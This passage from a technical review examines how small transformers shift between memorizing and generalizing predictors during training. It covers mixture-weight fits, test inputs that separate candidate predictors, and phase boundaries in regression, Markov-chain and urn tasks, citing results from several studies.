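where p_a is candidate a's list of probabilities for the next symbol. The ban on negative weights prevents the fit from using one candidate to cancel another. They fitted the weights on sequences from 300 chains, all from the training set, and repeated the fit across checkpoints and values of D. They chose squared error over KL divergence because it avoided numerical difficulties and gave similar results when the fit was good.

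For the network that outputs 0.70 in the urn example, the best blend is 34 percent M and 66 percent G, since 0.34 × 0.765 + 0.66 × 0.667 = 0.70. The weight on M equals the relative distance, and this is no coincidence. With two candidates and the mean squared difference as d, both are

E[(h − G)·(M − G)] / E‖M − G‖²,

limited to the range from 0 to 1. The network that outputs 0.5 accordingly gets a weight of 100 percent on G. The fit does leave an error of 0.167 in its forecast for red, however, and a researcher who reports this residual will see that the blend is a poor description.

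In Park and colleagues' experiments, the residual was around 0.001 in most settings and about 0.005 at the boundaries between algorithmic phases, where the best-matching candidate changes. By comparison, assigning all ten symbols the same probability gives an average squared error of about 0.08 on the randomly drawn rows of a transition table, so the blend was a good approximation even at the boundaries.

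The researchers also ran the fit with four arbitrary candidates, such as one that always predicts the same symbol. The method always returns weights, but these stayed largely constant during training and showed no phases. When the researchers fitted all eight candidates together, the arbitrary ones received almost no weight. This control makes it unlikely that the fitting procedure itself produced the phases, but it does not rule out a missing candidate that resembles one of the original four.

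Mixture weights are also ambiguous when the candidates are too similar on the test inputs. Suppose we add a third candidate to the urn example that predicts from raw frequencies and gives red a probability of 0.75. A blend of 40 percent raw frequencies and 60 percent G also gives 0.70, so we cannot distinguish it from the blend of M and G in this context. We can distinguish them in a context with a single red ball, where the blend with raw frequencies gives 0.80 and the blend with M gives 0.67. The weights are guaranteed to be unique if no candidate's outputs across all the test inputs are a combination of the others' outputs with coefficients that sum to one.

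Park and colleagues found a mild case of this overlap when they tested another candidate. This candidate uses single-symbol counts to identify the training chain, then predicts from that chain's long-run frequencies, ignoring the current symbol. It received a small weight, mostly at high D, where it overlapped with the candidate that only counts symbols. They left it out of their main analysis.

### Test inputs and context lengths

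A distance or a mixture weight describes a network on a particular set of inputs. Park and colleagues used the weights from familiar chains to predict performance on unfamiliar ones, and they correctly predicted when it would rise and fall. However, the networks always did slightly better than predicted. The researchers suggest that a network may rely more on memorized chains when the sequence looks familiar. If so, no single set of weights describes the network on both kinds of input.

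Averaging over context lengths can hide a mismatch that occurs only early in a sequence. In Feder and Urbanke's test with scrambled token labels, the two-layer transformer nearly matched informed Bayes after 1,024 tokens but was 0.209 bits behind it after 32 tokens. Four-layer transformers reduced that gap to 0.062 bits, an improvement that testing only long contexts would have missed. On an urn from the training set, the predictions of M and G converge as the draws accumulate, so the model's average distance to both is small when long contexts dominate the average.

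The opposite problem arises when a few early positions dominate the average. Wurgaft and colleagues found that most late tokens added almost nothing to their candidates' losses, while a few early ones produced large spikes. To get a stable average, they used a median of means, which divides the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages.

### Baselines and noise

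A small distance is hard to interpret without a baseline. Gibson and colleagues found that at high D, early in training, their networks looked similar to both 1-Gen and 1-Mem. Both candidates were then close to a uniform forecast, which gives every symbol the same probability, so a network that had learned almost nothing would also have looked similar to them. In a later test of stripped-down networks, they divided each divergence by the one expected from a uniform forecast, so a value of 1 means no better than uniform. Wurgaft and colleagues similarly set the top of their color scale for the urn task by the error of a predictor that always outputs the average urn.

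Park and colleagues built a baseline into a separate test for memorization. They found the training chain closest to the network's forecasts, but with many chains to choose from, one may be close by chance. They therefore drew an equal number of new chains and found the closest of those too. Their score is

1 − (smallest KL divergence from a training chain) / (smallest KL divergence from a new chain),

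limited to the range from 0 to 1. A network with no preference for the training chains should score about 0.

Noise matters most when the candidates nearly agree. With two candidates, an error of ε in the network's forecast changes the mixture weight by ε divided by the difference between the candidates' forecasts. After three reds and a blue, that difference is 0.098, so an error of 0.01 changes the weight by about 10 percentage points. After a single red ball, M's forecast is 0.680 and G's is 0.667, so the same error changes the weight by 75 percentage points.

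Repeating the training gives a rough noise floor, below which differences are not worth interpreting. In one of Feder and Urbanke's tasks, two four-layer transformers with the same design and training data had gaps of 0.0052 and 0.0025 bits after four tokens. If two candidates' distances from a network differ by only 0.002 bits on such a task, another training run could easily reverse their order.

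## Choosing inputs on which the candidates disagree

Inputs on which two candidates agree give no evidence for one over the other, no matter how many are tested. To tell the candidates apart, a researcher has to find or construct inputs on which their outputs differ by more than the measurement noise.

### Where candidates agree

dMMSE and ridge regression grow more alike as the task diversity D rises, but Raventós and colleagues could still tell which one their networks resembled, because the networks approached ridge regression at a much lower D than dMMSE did. At about 2¹⁵ tasks, the networks matched ridge regression on new tasks while dMMSE still did much worse. The candidates are also easier to tell apart when the task vector has more weights, because a fixed number of training vectors covers a larger space more thinly. At 2²⁰ tasks, increasing the number of weights from 8 to 32 moved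 the two candidates further apart but hardly changed the network's distance from ridge regression.

A long context leads both candidates to the same answer on a training task. On a new task, it makes them disagree, because the generalizing predictor converges on the new task while the memorizing one settles on a single wrong task. Park and colleagues found that the memorizing predictors' forecasts for new Markov chains get worse as the context grows. With ten symbols, a new chain is usually further from its nearest neighbor in the training set than from the average of all the training chains, so the memorizing predictor forecasts better with a short context, which keeps it near that average.

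Two candidates can also agree because both are nearly uniform, as 1-Gen and 1-Mem are at high D in Gibson and colleagues' experiments.

### Shuffling the context

Park and colleagues tested whether a network uses neighboring pairs of symbols. They drew contexts of 400 symbols from a training chain and measured how far the network's forecasts were from the chain's true transition probabilities. Then they shuffled each context, which keeps the count of every symbol but destroys the information in the pairs, and measured the error again. Their score, limited to the range from 0 to 1, is the increase in error divided by the error of a forecast that uses the chain's long-run frequencies and ignores the current symbol.

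In the earlier example with two symbols, suppose shuffling turns ABABA into AABBA. The single-symbol candidates' forecasts for B stay at 0.43 for 1-Gen and 0.50 for 1-Mem, while the pair-based candidates' forecasts drop from 0.75 to 0.50 for 2-Gen and from 0.90 to 0.50 for 2-Mem.

This test does not need a formula for any candidate. It detects a property shared by a family of rules, including pair-based rules that nobody has written down. However, a shuffled context is unlike the training sequences. If the network does badly because the context is unfamiliar, that will be scored as use of pairs.

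### Comparing the output with training chains and fresh chains

Park and colleagues' memorization score compares the nearest training chain with the nearest fresh one. If the context came from a training chain, a generalizing network would also produce forecasts close to that chain, so it would look like a memorizing one. The researchers therefore took the contexts from another chain that was in neither the training set nor the fresh set.

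They gave the network ten contexts from this chain, each ending in a different symbol. The ten forecasts form a complete table of transition probabilities, which they compared with every training chain and every fresh chain. A generalizing network estimates the chain that produced its context, so its table should be about equally far from the two sets. A memorizing network whose forecasts come from a single training chain reproduces that chain's table and scores close to 1. If it is still averaging over many training chains, its table may not be close to any of them, so a low score does not rule out memorization.

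Together, the two tests sort networks into four groups, one for each candidate, by whether they use pairs and whether they favor the training chains. Park and colleagues found the same division when they measured KL divergence directly.

### A path between two training tasks

Raventós and colleagues built test inputs that change gradually from familiar to new. They took two weight vectors from the training set, w_i and w_j, and created the tasks

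w_α = ½(‖w_i‖ + ‖w_j‖) · [αw_i + (1 − α)w_j] / ‖αw_i + (1 − α)w_j‖,

with α running from 0 to 1. The ends of the path are training tasks and the middle is a new one. The first factor keeps the length of the vector at the average of the two original lengths. Without it, the midpoint between (1, 0) and (0, 1) would be (0.5, 0.5), which is about 30 percent shorter than either. With it, the midpoint is (0.71, 0.71). The correction matters because ridge regression pulls its estimates toward zero and so has an advantage on short vectors.

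At each point, the researchers compared the errors of the network, dMMSE and ridge regression, averaged over many pairs of training tasks. With 2⁵ training tasks, the network's error followed dMMSE's along the whole path and was well above ridge regression's in the middle. With 2¹⁰ tasks, the network did better than dMMSE in the middle but not as well as ridge regression. With 2¹⁵ tasks, it matched ridge regression even in the middle. dMMSE did poorly in the middle for all three numbers of tasks.

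### Training data that fit two rules

The inputs so far separate candidates that fit the training data unequally well, but when two rules both fit it perfectly, only inputs of a kind absent from training can separate them. English yes/no questions are a well-known example from linguistics. To turn "the zebra does chuckle" into a question, a speaker moves "does" to the front. A hierarchical rule would move the main verb's auxiliary, which requires knowing the structure of the sentence. A simpler, linear rule would move whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules disagree on "your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", where the hierarchical rule moves "do" and the linear rule moves "don't". Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear such questions and yet all learn the hierarchical rule, so they must have an innate bias toward it.

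McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, tested whether neural networks without a built-in bias would learn the same rule. They used recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time. In each of the 120,000 training examples, the network had to either copy a sentence or turn it into a question. The researchers left out questions made from sentences with a relative clause on the subject, the only questions on which the rules give different results. They kept such sentences in the copying task, so the training data included this sentence type but not its question form.

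Even the best design got only about 13 percent of the withheld questions exactly right, mostly because of errors unrelated to the choice of rule, such as repeated or confused words. The researchers therefore scored only the first word, which is the auxiliary the network has moved, and used only sentences with two different auxiliaries. Where auxiliaries had to agree with their subjects, the researchers chose sentences in which both auxiliaries agreed with the subject of the sentence, so that a network could not find the right one from agreement alone.

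Only one of six network designs strongly favored the hierarchical rule. The same researchers extended the experiment in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), training 100 networks of each design from different random starting weights. For the gated recurrent unit, a common type of recurrent network, the median rate of producing the main auxiliary was 1 percent without attention, 78 percent with one form of attention and 17 percent with another. For a different design, individual networks ranged from 17 to 90 percent. Most designs produced one of the two predicted auxiliaries over 98 percent of the time, which is good evidence that the two rules covered the plausible first words.

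Later studies used transformers and found that the result depends on when in training the model is tested. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) reports that performance on the separating sentences kept improving long after performance on familiar sentences had leveled off. Earlier studies had stopped training too soon and so concluded that transformers fail this test. The preference for the hierarchical rule first strengthened and then weakened as the networks got deeper.

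The answer also varies from one training run to another. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained networks from 80 random seeds on each of several mixtures of sentences. In this test, the hierarchical rule scores 100 percent and the linear rule scores 0. When 90 percent of the data encouraged the hierarchical rule, three-layer networks clustered around 70 percent, so individual networks applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100 percent, but some scored 0. An average over seeds would hide this difference, since seven networks at 100 percent and three at 0 also average 70. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) links the inconsistency to competition between the rules. Training was stable in runs where the network settled on one rule and unstable in the others.

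A test designed to separate two rules may not separate them from a third. McCoy and colleagues also used a second task, in which the network changes a verb from past to present tense and must make it agree with its subject. In "my walrus by the yaks giggled", the hierarchical rule gives "giggles", while agreement with the nearest noun gives "giggle". *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) points out that agreement with the first noun also gives "giggles" and needs no knowledge of structure. Some of the paper's transformers scored well on the test, but a simple classifier did no better than 50 percent at recovering syntactic categories from their internal activity. The same kind of classifier reached 99 percent for transformers trained to predict every word.

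When networks are trained on more natural data, their behavior may match neither rule. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) trained networks on transcripts of speech to children and tested them on questions on which the rules disagree. The networks' choices depended on word order and on which words appeared.

Inputs on which the candidates agree can still serve as controls. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) tracks rules through training using pairs of conditions, one in which a rule conflicts with a competing surface cue and one in which the two agree. When a network stops following the rule in the conflict condition, the study counts the rule as displaced only if the network still succeeds when the rule and cue agree. Otherwise, the network may have lost the ability to handle that kind of sentence.

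### Four predictions from informed Bayes

Besides asking which candidate was closer, Feder and Urbanke used informed Bayes to predict how a transformer would behave in four new situations, then measured its behavior. They kept the transformers' weights fixed and gave neither predictor any information about the changed conditions.

**A scrambled table.** The first test is the one described earlier, in which the researchers scrambled the table that links 64 tokens to pairs of values. The two values, U and V, follow separate Markov chains. Scrambling makes them appear to depend on each other, but informed Bayes goes on treating them as separate. However long the context, it cannot remove an extra loss of

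R = H(U′|U) + H(V′|V) − H(U′,V′|U,V),

where U′ and V′ are the next values and H is the average number of bits of uncertainty that remain about the items before the bar when those after it are known. In the main experiment, the first two terms came to 5.345 bits and the last to 3.108, so the predicted extra loss was 2.237 bits. The two-layer transformer's was 2.309 after 1,024 tokens. Most of the difference arises because the prediction is for an infinitely long context, and informed Bayes itself was still at 2.299 at that point. With less predictable chains, the limit was 0.966 bits, and informed Bayes and the transformer had reached 1.039 and 1.040.

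In the second test, the researchers left the table intact but replaced the transition probabilities of one or both values after 256 tokens. Informed Bayes adapts slowly because it assumes the source never changes. Its forecast for a pair is the product of a separate forecast for each value, and the true distribution factors the same way. The KL divergence between them is therefore the sum of one term for each value, so two changes should increase the divergence twice as much as one.

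After 1,024 tokens, the transformer's extra loss relative to a forecaster who knows the source was 0.066 bits with no change, 0.239 with one and 0.416 with two. One change added about 0.173 bits. Doubling that increase gives a prediction of 0.345 for two changes, and the measured increase was 0.350. Only the factor of two comes from the theory, and any predictor that handles the two values separately and in the same way would show this doubling. The sizes of the losses are more specific evidence for informed Bayes, which had an extra loss of 0.236 bits with one change and 0.417 with two.

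When the current token has not appeared before, a predictor that only records what followed each token has no data to use. In one of the sources, all the transition probabilities reflect a shared preference for certain tokens, so informed Bayes can still learn something about the next token from what followed other tokens. In a control source without a shared preference, informed Bayes should assign equal probability to all 64 tokens.

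The transformers did both. In one setting with a shared preference, the transformer's loss was 0.793 bits below that of a uniform forecast and within 0.006 bits of informed Bayes. In the control, its loss was less than 0.001 bits above the uniform forecast's. A heuristic that predicts from overall token counts had a loss 0.337 bits above the uniform forecast's in the same control setting. But it was nearly as good as informed Bayes in some settings with a shared preference, so those settings alone would not have ruled it out.

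When a token recurs, a predictor can copy by giving a higher probability to whatever followed that token last time. Copying helps only if the order of the tokens carries information. To measure the benefit, Feder and Urbanke trained pairs of four-layer transformers, one on ordinary sequences and the other on the same sequences shuffled after the first token. The second could learn token frequencies but not copying. They tested both on ordinary sequences and took the difference between their losses. To predict this difference theoretically, they compared informed Bayes with a Bayesian predictor that uses only frequencies.

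In one setting where order matters, the predicted gain after 64 tokens was 0.262 bits and the measured gain was 0.263, each with a standard error of nearly 0.03. Where order carries no information, looking for it should slightly reduce performance. The transformers did lose 0.067 and 0.061 bits after 32 tokens in two runs, about twice the predicted 0.031.

### How large the network has to be

These predictions apply only to a network that has learned the structure of its source. Feder and Urbanke measured how much capacity and training that takes for two sources. In one, the table of pairs is hidden and changes with every sequence. The other has the shared preference, in the setting where token order carries no information. The results table gives the gap to informed Bayes in bits per token for two training runs.

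| Layers | Training sequences | Hidden table, after 1,024 tokens | Shared preference, after 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4 million | 0.105 and 0.096 | 0.217 and 0.220 |
| 4 | 6.4 million | 0.071 and 0.037 | 0.040 and 0.029 |
| 4 | 25.6 million | 0.069 and 0.019 | 0.028 and 0.026 |
| 8 | 25.6 million | 0.002 and 0.002 | 0.007 and 0.003 |

Two layers were enough when the table of pairs was fixed, so a two-layer transformer could pass the first two tests. For the third, the researchers used eight-layer networks on the source with a shared preference. Chance had a large effect on the four-layer networks. With the hidden table and the longer training, one run had a gap more than three times as large as the other's.

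### Why a successful prediction is stronger evidence than a fit

A blend of four candidates has three weights that the researcher can adjust after seeing the network's outputs. The source family and the prior fully determined the predicted loss under a scrambled table, so the researcher could not adjust it afterward, and the transformer's actual loss could have been very different.

The tests can also rule out rival candidates. One such candidate is a predictor that treats the 64 tokens as an ordinary Markov chain and ignores pairs. For this predictor, scrambling the table only renames the symbols, so its loss would not change, and its extra loss would keep falling toward zero as the context grew. A transformer that worked this way would not have leveled off near 2.3 bits. In a separate experiment on how many tokens a predictor needs to reach a given accuracy, Feder and Urbanke saved all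 the Bayesian forecasts before running the transformer. The Bayesian predictor and the transformer reached the target at the same tested context length in six of twelve comparisons, and were one step apart, a difference of about 20 percent, in the other six.

Some of their other predictions were less accurate. The transformer trained on coins with biases of 20 and 80 percent matched informed Bayes almost perfectly on those coins. When the researchers gave it a coin with a 40 percent bias, its extra loss after 256 tosses was 0.130 bits, not the predicted 0.151. When a coin switched from 20 to 80 percent after 128 tosses, the transformer adapted sooner than predicted, and at one point its loss was 0.174 bits below that of informed Bayes. In the same tests, the loss of the transformer trained on coins of every bias stayed within 0.009 bits of the predicted value. A candidate that closely matches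 a network on familiar inputs may therefore not predict its behavior on unfamiliar ones.

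## How the best-matching candidate changes during training

The candidate predictor that best matches a network's behavior can change during training. An algorithmic phase is a range of training conditions in which one candidate matches best, and a transition is a change from one phase to another. The two conditions researchers vary most are the number of training steps and the task diversity D, so they often plot phases as regions with steps on one axis and D on the other.

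Such a map shows a sharp line at every transition, even where the network changes gradually. Suppose a network's outputs are a blend of the memorizing predictor M and the generalizing predictor G, and the weight on M rises by one percentage point every thousand steps. The best match flips from G to M when the weight passes 50 percent, even though the weight changes no faster there than at any other step. To tell an abrupt switch from a gradual one, a researcher has to look at how quickly the distances or mixture weights change. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues found that the relative distance followed an S-shaped curve, so the networks changed continuously but fastest near the boundary between M and G.

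### Regression with a fixed list of tasks

Most later work on these transitions starts from the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues. The tasks had eight weights and up to 16 examples, and the main eight-layer network trained for 500,000 steps on 256 sequences per step, or 128 million sequences. With this amount of training, the network's behavior shifted smoothly from dMMSE (the regression version of M) to ridge regression (the version of G) as the number of tasks increased from around 64 to about 2¹⁵.

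The researchers then gave the networks more sequences from the same tasks by raising the batch size from 256 to 512 and 1,024. The extra data moved networks trained on 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ tasks away from ridge regression, but it moved those trained on 2¹⁵ or more closer to ridge regression on both training and new tasks, even though dMMSE has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues therefore place a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Doubling the number of training steps had almost the same effect as doubling the batch size and gave the same threshold.

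The direction of movement changes at the threshold, but the best match changes at a different point. A network trained on 2¹⁰ tasks already did better than dMMSE on new tasks, but more data moved it back toward dMMSE.

If more data makes networks on opposite sides of the threshold differ more, it must also make the change from dMMSE to ridge regression steeper. Raventós and colleagues extrapolate from a fourfold range of batch sizes to infer that the change would become abrupt with unlimited sequences per task.

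To study the course of training, they used a smaller network with four layers, whose threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. With fewer tasks, the network's distance from ridge regression fell at first, reached a minimum and then grew as the network approached dMMSE. This pattern is called transient generalization: a network behaves like the generalizing predictor for part of its training and later moves toward the memorizing one. For up to 2¹⁰ tasks, the step t* at which the network was closest to ridge regression followed a power law,

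t* ∝ D^0.47,

so doubling the number of tasks delayed the turning point by about 38 percent.

With more tasks than that, the distance from ridge regression fell until the end of the run. The turning point might have come later, so the researchers extended training from 500,000 to 2 million steps, with 512 sequences per step, but the threshold did not move. Under the power law, going from 2¹⁰ to 2¹² tasks should have made t* only 1.9 times as long, but with 2¹² tasks the distance never began to rise. Raventós and colleagues take this as evidence that training proceeds differently above the threshold and was not just stopped too early. They acknowledge that the runs were finite and that the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, shrank toward the end. Smaller updates would also make a late move away from ridge regression harder to see.

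### Passing near ridge regression on the way to dMMSE

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024) briefly described the same approach and departure in regression networks. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) examined it in detail in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained a two-layer network with 2.65 million weights for 150,000 steps of 1,024 sequences each. The tasks again had eight weights and up to 16 examples, but half the noise variance. D ranged from 1 to 2¹⁵, and one more run drew a new task for every sequence.

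Every run started from the same random weights, and each longer list of tasks contained all the shorter ones. This makes the runs easy to compare, but one starting point is not enough to measure how much the boundaries vary by chance. The researchers saved 2,203 checkpoints per run, many of them early, when a network changes fastest.

The loss on new tasks was measured at each checkpoint. Ridge regression is optimal on these tasks, so a loss that falls and then rises means the network approached ridge regression and then moved away from it.

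| D | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Closest candidate at step 150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,860 | dMMSE |
| 16 | 2,570 | dMMSE |
| 64 | 9,200 | dMMSE |
| 128 | 14,700 | dMMSE |
| 256 | 29,700 | between the two |
| 362 | 28,300 | ridge regression |
| 724 | 39,900 | ridge regression |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | ridge regression |
| 4,096 | 150,000 | ridge regression |

With 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell toward that of ridge regression and then rose to that of dMMSE. Testing only the final network with 128 tasks would show a good match to dMMSE, but not that the network had been close to ridge regression at step 14,700. The transient phase appeared and disappeared gradually as D increased. With 6 or 8 tasks the loss dipped only partway, and with 182 or 256 tasks it rose only partway after the dip.

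Carroll and colleagues describe the networks with 362 or more tasks as going directly to ridge regression and staying there. But for the networks with 362 to 724 tasks, the loss on new tasks was lowest before step 40,000, long before training ended. This could be a chance fluctuation on a nearly flat curve or the start of a very slow move away from ridge regression. The networks with 182 and 256 tasks had not settled, since their training loss was still falling slowly when the runs stopped.

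The boundary Carroll and colleagues found, between 128 and 362 tasks, is roughly a hundredth of the threshold Raventós and colleagues reported. Much of the gap may come from the definitions. Carroll and colleagues classified each network by where it ended up, while Raventós and colleagues looked at which direction additional data moved it. If the networks of Raventós and colleagues are also classified by where they ended up, they stopped performing like dMMSE above about 64 tasks, which is much closer to Carroll and colleagues' boundary. The two studies' networks also differed in depth and width.

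### Four phases in the Markov-chain task

In the Markov-chain task, training can change whether a network relies on memorized chains and whether it uses single symbols or neighboring pairs. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman et al., 2024) studied only the change from single symbols to pairs. Every training sequence came from a new chain, so there was no fixed list to memorize. The transformers began by giving all symbols the same probability (the uniform forecast), then predicted from the frequencies of single symbols (1-Gen), and then moved rapidly to the frequencies of pairs (2-Gen).

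Park and colleagues used fixed lists of 4 to 2,048 chains, each with ten states, which made the memorizing candidates 1-Mem and 2-Mem possible as well. They trained two-layer networks for 107,978 steps, with 128 sequences of 512 symbols per step. The networks relied on single symbols early in training and on pairs later. They resembled the memorizing candidates when there were few chains and the generalizing ones when there were many. Each of the four candidates was therefore the best match for some combinations of training time and number of chains.

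At step 839, the networks' error on unseen chains, measured by KL divergence, fell slowly as the number of training chains, D, rose to 64, and then dropped abruptly. Above 64 chains, the networks did almost as well on unseen chains as on the training chains. With 128 chains, the error on both kinds of chain dropped at about step 600, but afterward the error on unseen chains began to rise while the error on the training chains kept falling. Park and colleagues saw this transient generalization mainly between 32 and 1,024 chains.

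With 64 chains, the mixture weights show that the network changed from 1-Gen to 2-Gen. After about 1,000 steps, the weight on 2-Mem slowly grew while the weight on 2-Gen fell. 2-Mem predicts better than 2-Gen only on the training chains, so this shift lowered the error on those chains and raised it on unseen ones.

This is why the researchers could fit weights on the training chains, apply them to the candidates' forecasts for unseen chains, and predict the network's performance there. The prediction also worked in a run with 128 chains and a different way of encoding each symbol's position. In that run, the network resembled 1-Mem for a long time before 2-Gen and 2-Mem appeared. When 2-Gen appeared, the network's forecasts improved only slightly on the training chains but greatly on unseen ones. The error on the training chains, which is essentially the training loss, fell smoothly throughout.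 A smooth training loss can therefore hide a transition between two candidates that do about equally well on the training tasks, even if their performance differs greatly on other tasks.

The best match can also depend on the length of the context. With 32 chains and enough training, a network's forecasts blended 2-Mem and 1-Gen, with 2-Mem dominant for short contexts. As the context grew, the network's error on unseen chains rose and then fell. The phase maps of Park and colleagues mostly describe contexts of 400 symbols, and the boundaries could be different for much shorter contexts.

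### Two boundaries and a power law

Gibson and colleagues repeated the ten-state experiment with sequences of 256 symbols and estimated where the boundaries lie. For nearly every number of training chains, D, the networks started closest to 1-Gen. With fewer than about 94 chains, they moved to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem, without generalizing to unseen chains. With more than about 94, they jumped from 1-Gen to 2-Gen, at a time that did not depend on D.

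The lower boundary separates two outcomes. The researchers trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains from different random starting weights. Most either reached 2-Gen early or had not reached it after 50,000 steps. In a related test with 16 starting points, the boundary fell at a slightly different D for each, so the researchers aligned the curves at their boundaries before combining them. In these tests, they identified 2-Gen from the network's internal attention pattern, not its outputs.

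Above 94 chains, a network that has reached 2-Gen may still move to 2-Mem later. Gibson and colleagues measured the length of the generalizing period, Δτ, from the onset of 2-Gen until the training loss fell below that of 2-Gen. No predictor can get below that loss on the training chains without memorizing something about them. The period grew with D approximately as

Δτ ∝ (D* − D)^(−γ), with γ ≈ 2 and D* ≈ 7,000.

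By this formula, the period is four times as long for 4,000 chains as for 1,000, because 4,000 is half as far from D*. For 6,000 chains, it is 36 times as long as for 1,000. These ratios leave out the linear term in the full fit. The period becomes infinite at D*, so Gibson and colleagues hypothesize that networks trained on more than about 7,000 chains generalize indefinitely.

No experiment can observe an infinite period, so the figure of 7,000 depends on the shape of the fitted curve. A second estimate projected the fraction of training chains that the networks would have memorized by the end of learning. This fraction declined once D passed about 256, and a straight line through the data reaches zero at about 5,000 chains. The researchers consider the two estimates consistent, but each is an extrapolation based on four random starting points.

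The second estimate also shows that a network can memorize some of its training chains and not others. Its average position between 2-Gen and 2-Mem may then hide differences between chains. A network could meet the loss criterion that ends the generalizing period while still generalizing on many of them.

### What moves the boundaries

Larger networks generally still memorize at higher task diversity. When Park and colleagues made their network four times as wide, the number of chains needed to observe 2-Gen rose sixteenfold, to 1,024. Wurgaft and colleagues also found more memorization when they widened the feed-forward layers, which process what the attention layers retrieve. Raventós and colleagues found in their regression experiments that making the four-layer network wider or deeper raised the threshold, but making the eight-layer network wider did not. They suggest that the eight-layer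 network was already large enough that width no longer mattered. Carroll and colleagues found slightly lower thresholds in smaller versions of their network.

These comparisons depend on how long each network trains. Kirsch and colleagues (2022) reported that larger networks learn to generalize from context more readily, and Park and colleagues found the same when they trained every network for 10,000 steps. But larger networks learn more per step. When Park and colleagues gave every network the same total computation, the smaller ones reached 2-Gen at lower D. This meant training the smaller networks for many more steps, so neither comparison isolates the effect of size.

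Weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, has the opposite effect on the threshold to size. When Raventós and colleagues increased it over three orders of magnitude, the threshold fell steadily. The networks also performed worse, so a lower threshold did not mean better predictions on new tasks.

The number of values that define a task has no consistent effect on whether the network memorizes or generalizes. Park and colleagues reduced their chains from ten states to two, which cut the number of free probabilities in each chain from 90 to 2. The network could easily store so little information, and 2-Gen almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains, which suggests that bigger tasks favor generalization. But when Raventós and colleagues increased the number of regression weights from 8 to 16 and 32, the number of tasks needed for generalization rose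 from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶. They also used a larger network, lengthened the contexts, and adjusted the noise to keep the problems comparable. A bigger task is harder to store, but it can also be harder to solve by the general method, so increasing task size could favor either memorization or generalization.

Changing how states are encoded as tokens can remove a phase. Park and colleagues normally used one token per state. In one experiment, each token instead identified both the current state and the one before it, which takes 110 tokens for ten states. The network could then count pairs without first comparing neighboring positions, and the 1-Mem phase disappeared. 2-Gen appeared much later when the network used learned position codes instead of the usual rotary ones. Changing the batch size from 128 to 64 or 256 made no significant difference.

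### Does generalization last when there are many tasks?

Researchers disagree about what happens at high task diversity. Raventós and colleagues found that networks above the threshold only moved closer to ridge regression, in runs of up to 2 million steps with 512 sequences per step. These networks' training curves closely resembled those of a network that saw a new task in every sequence, and their weights were similar too. The training loss rose steeply along a straight line from the weights of the network with unlimited tasks to those of a network with a fixed list of fewer than 2¹³ tasks, but not when the list was much longer.

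Wurgaft and colleagues report a different result for the urn task. Even at high D, the relative distance slowly increased toward M as training continued, which they present as evidence against the claim that networks only approach G. They also found that the time a network takes to get halfway from G to M grows faster than linearly with D. Their formula gives a finite halfway time for every finite list of tasks on which M has a lower loss than G. When M and G give nearly the same outputs, that time can be so long that the network would keep generalizing for any practical length of training. For the last two halfway points they observed, the networks moved toward M more slowly than the formula predicted.

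Gibson and colleagues argue for a true upper limit on memorization, near 7,000 chains in their experiments. They acknowledge that the limit is hard to detect, because the training loss of a network with many chains keeps falling slowly and the network might eventually move to 2-Mem. Carroll and colleagues saw no clear departure from ridge regression within 150,000 steps when they used 362 or more tasks. They leave the reason open, but their possible explanations include that the network was too small to memorize the tasks, training was too short, or the network had lost some of its ability to change.

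Part of the disagreement may come from the measures. Raventós and colleagues tracked the network's absolute distance from ridge regression, while Wurgaft and colleagues tracked the network's relative distance from two candidates. A network can move closer to G on the first measure and toward M on the second. For example, suppose G predicts 0 on both of two test inputs, and M predicts 1 on the first and 0 on the second. The table shows a network at two checkpoints, with squared differences summed over the inputs.

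| Checkpoint | Prediction on input 1 | Prediction on input 2 | Squared distance from G | Squared distance from M | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 1.06 | 0.1 |
| Later | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.3 |

The network has corrected most of an error on the second input, where the candidates agree, and has moved toward M on the first, where they disagree. Its distance from G has fallen by more than half even though it has begun to memorize. Nobody has shown that memorization of this kind happened in the regression experiments, but a falling distance from ridge regression does not rule it out.

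The relative distance is also very sensitive to noise at high D because M and G nearly agree there. A shift from 0.1 to 0.2 could then reflect a tiny change in the outputs or an error unrelated to memorization.

The studies also timed different events. Raventós and colleagues recorded when a network was closest to ridge regression, Wurgaft and colleagues recorded when it was halfway to M, and Gibson and colleagues recorded when its training loss fell below that of 2-Gen. A network can start moving away from G long before it reaches the halfway point, so the exponent of 0.47 in the regression experiments does not contradict the faster-than-proportional growth in the urn task.

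Researchers still disagree about whether the time to memorization becomes infinite at some finite D. This might happen for Markov chains but not for urns, since an urn's list of color probabilities takes far less storage than a ten-state chain's full table. If even one network trained on well over 7,000 chains in Gibson and colleagues' set-up moved from 2-Gen to 2-Mem, that would refute their estimate of the limit. A network that stayed at 2-Gen would be weaker evidence for the estimate, because it might still reach 2-Mem in a longer run.

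## Why models move from one candidate to another

In transient generalization, a network first approaches the generalizing predictor G, even though the memorizing predictor M has a lower loss on the training tasks, and only later moves to M. Carroll and colleagues point out that these two stages seem to need opposite explanations. A preference for simple rules explains why the network approaches G, and a preference for low loss explains why it ends at M, but neither preference explains both stages.

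### The posterior odds of M and G

Wurgaft and colleagues explain both halves by a trade-off between loss and complexity. They describe training as if an ideal statistician were weighing two hypotheses, M and G, in the light of the training data. The network's forecast is then a weighted average,

forecast = p · M + (1 − p) · G,

where p is the posterior probability of M. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the odds on M is the sum of two terms: the evidence from the data and the odds before any data arrive.

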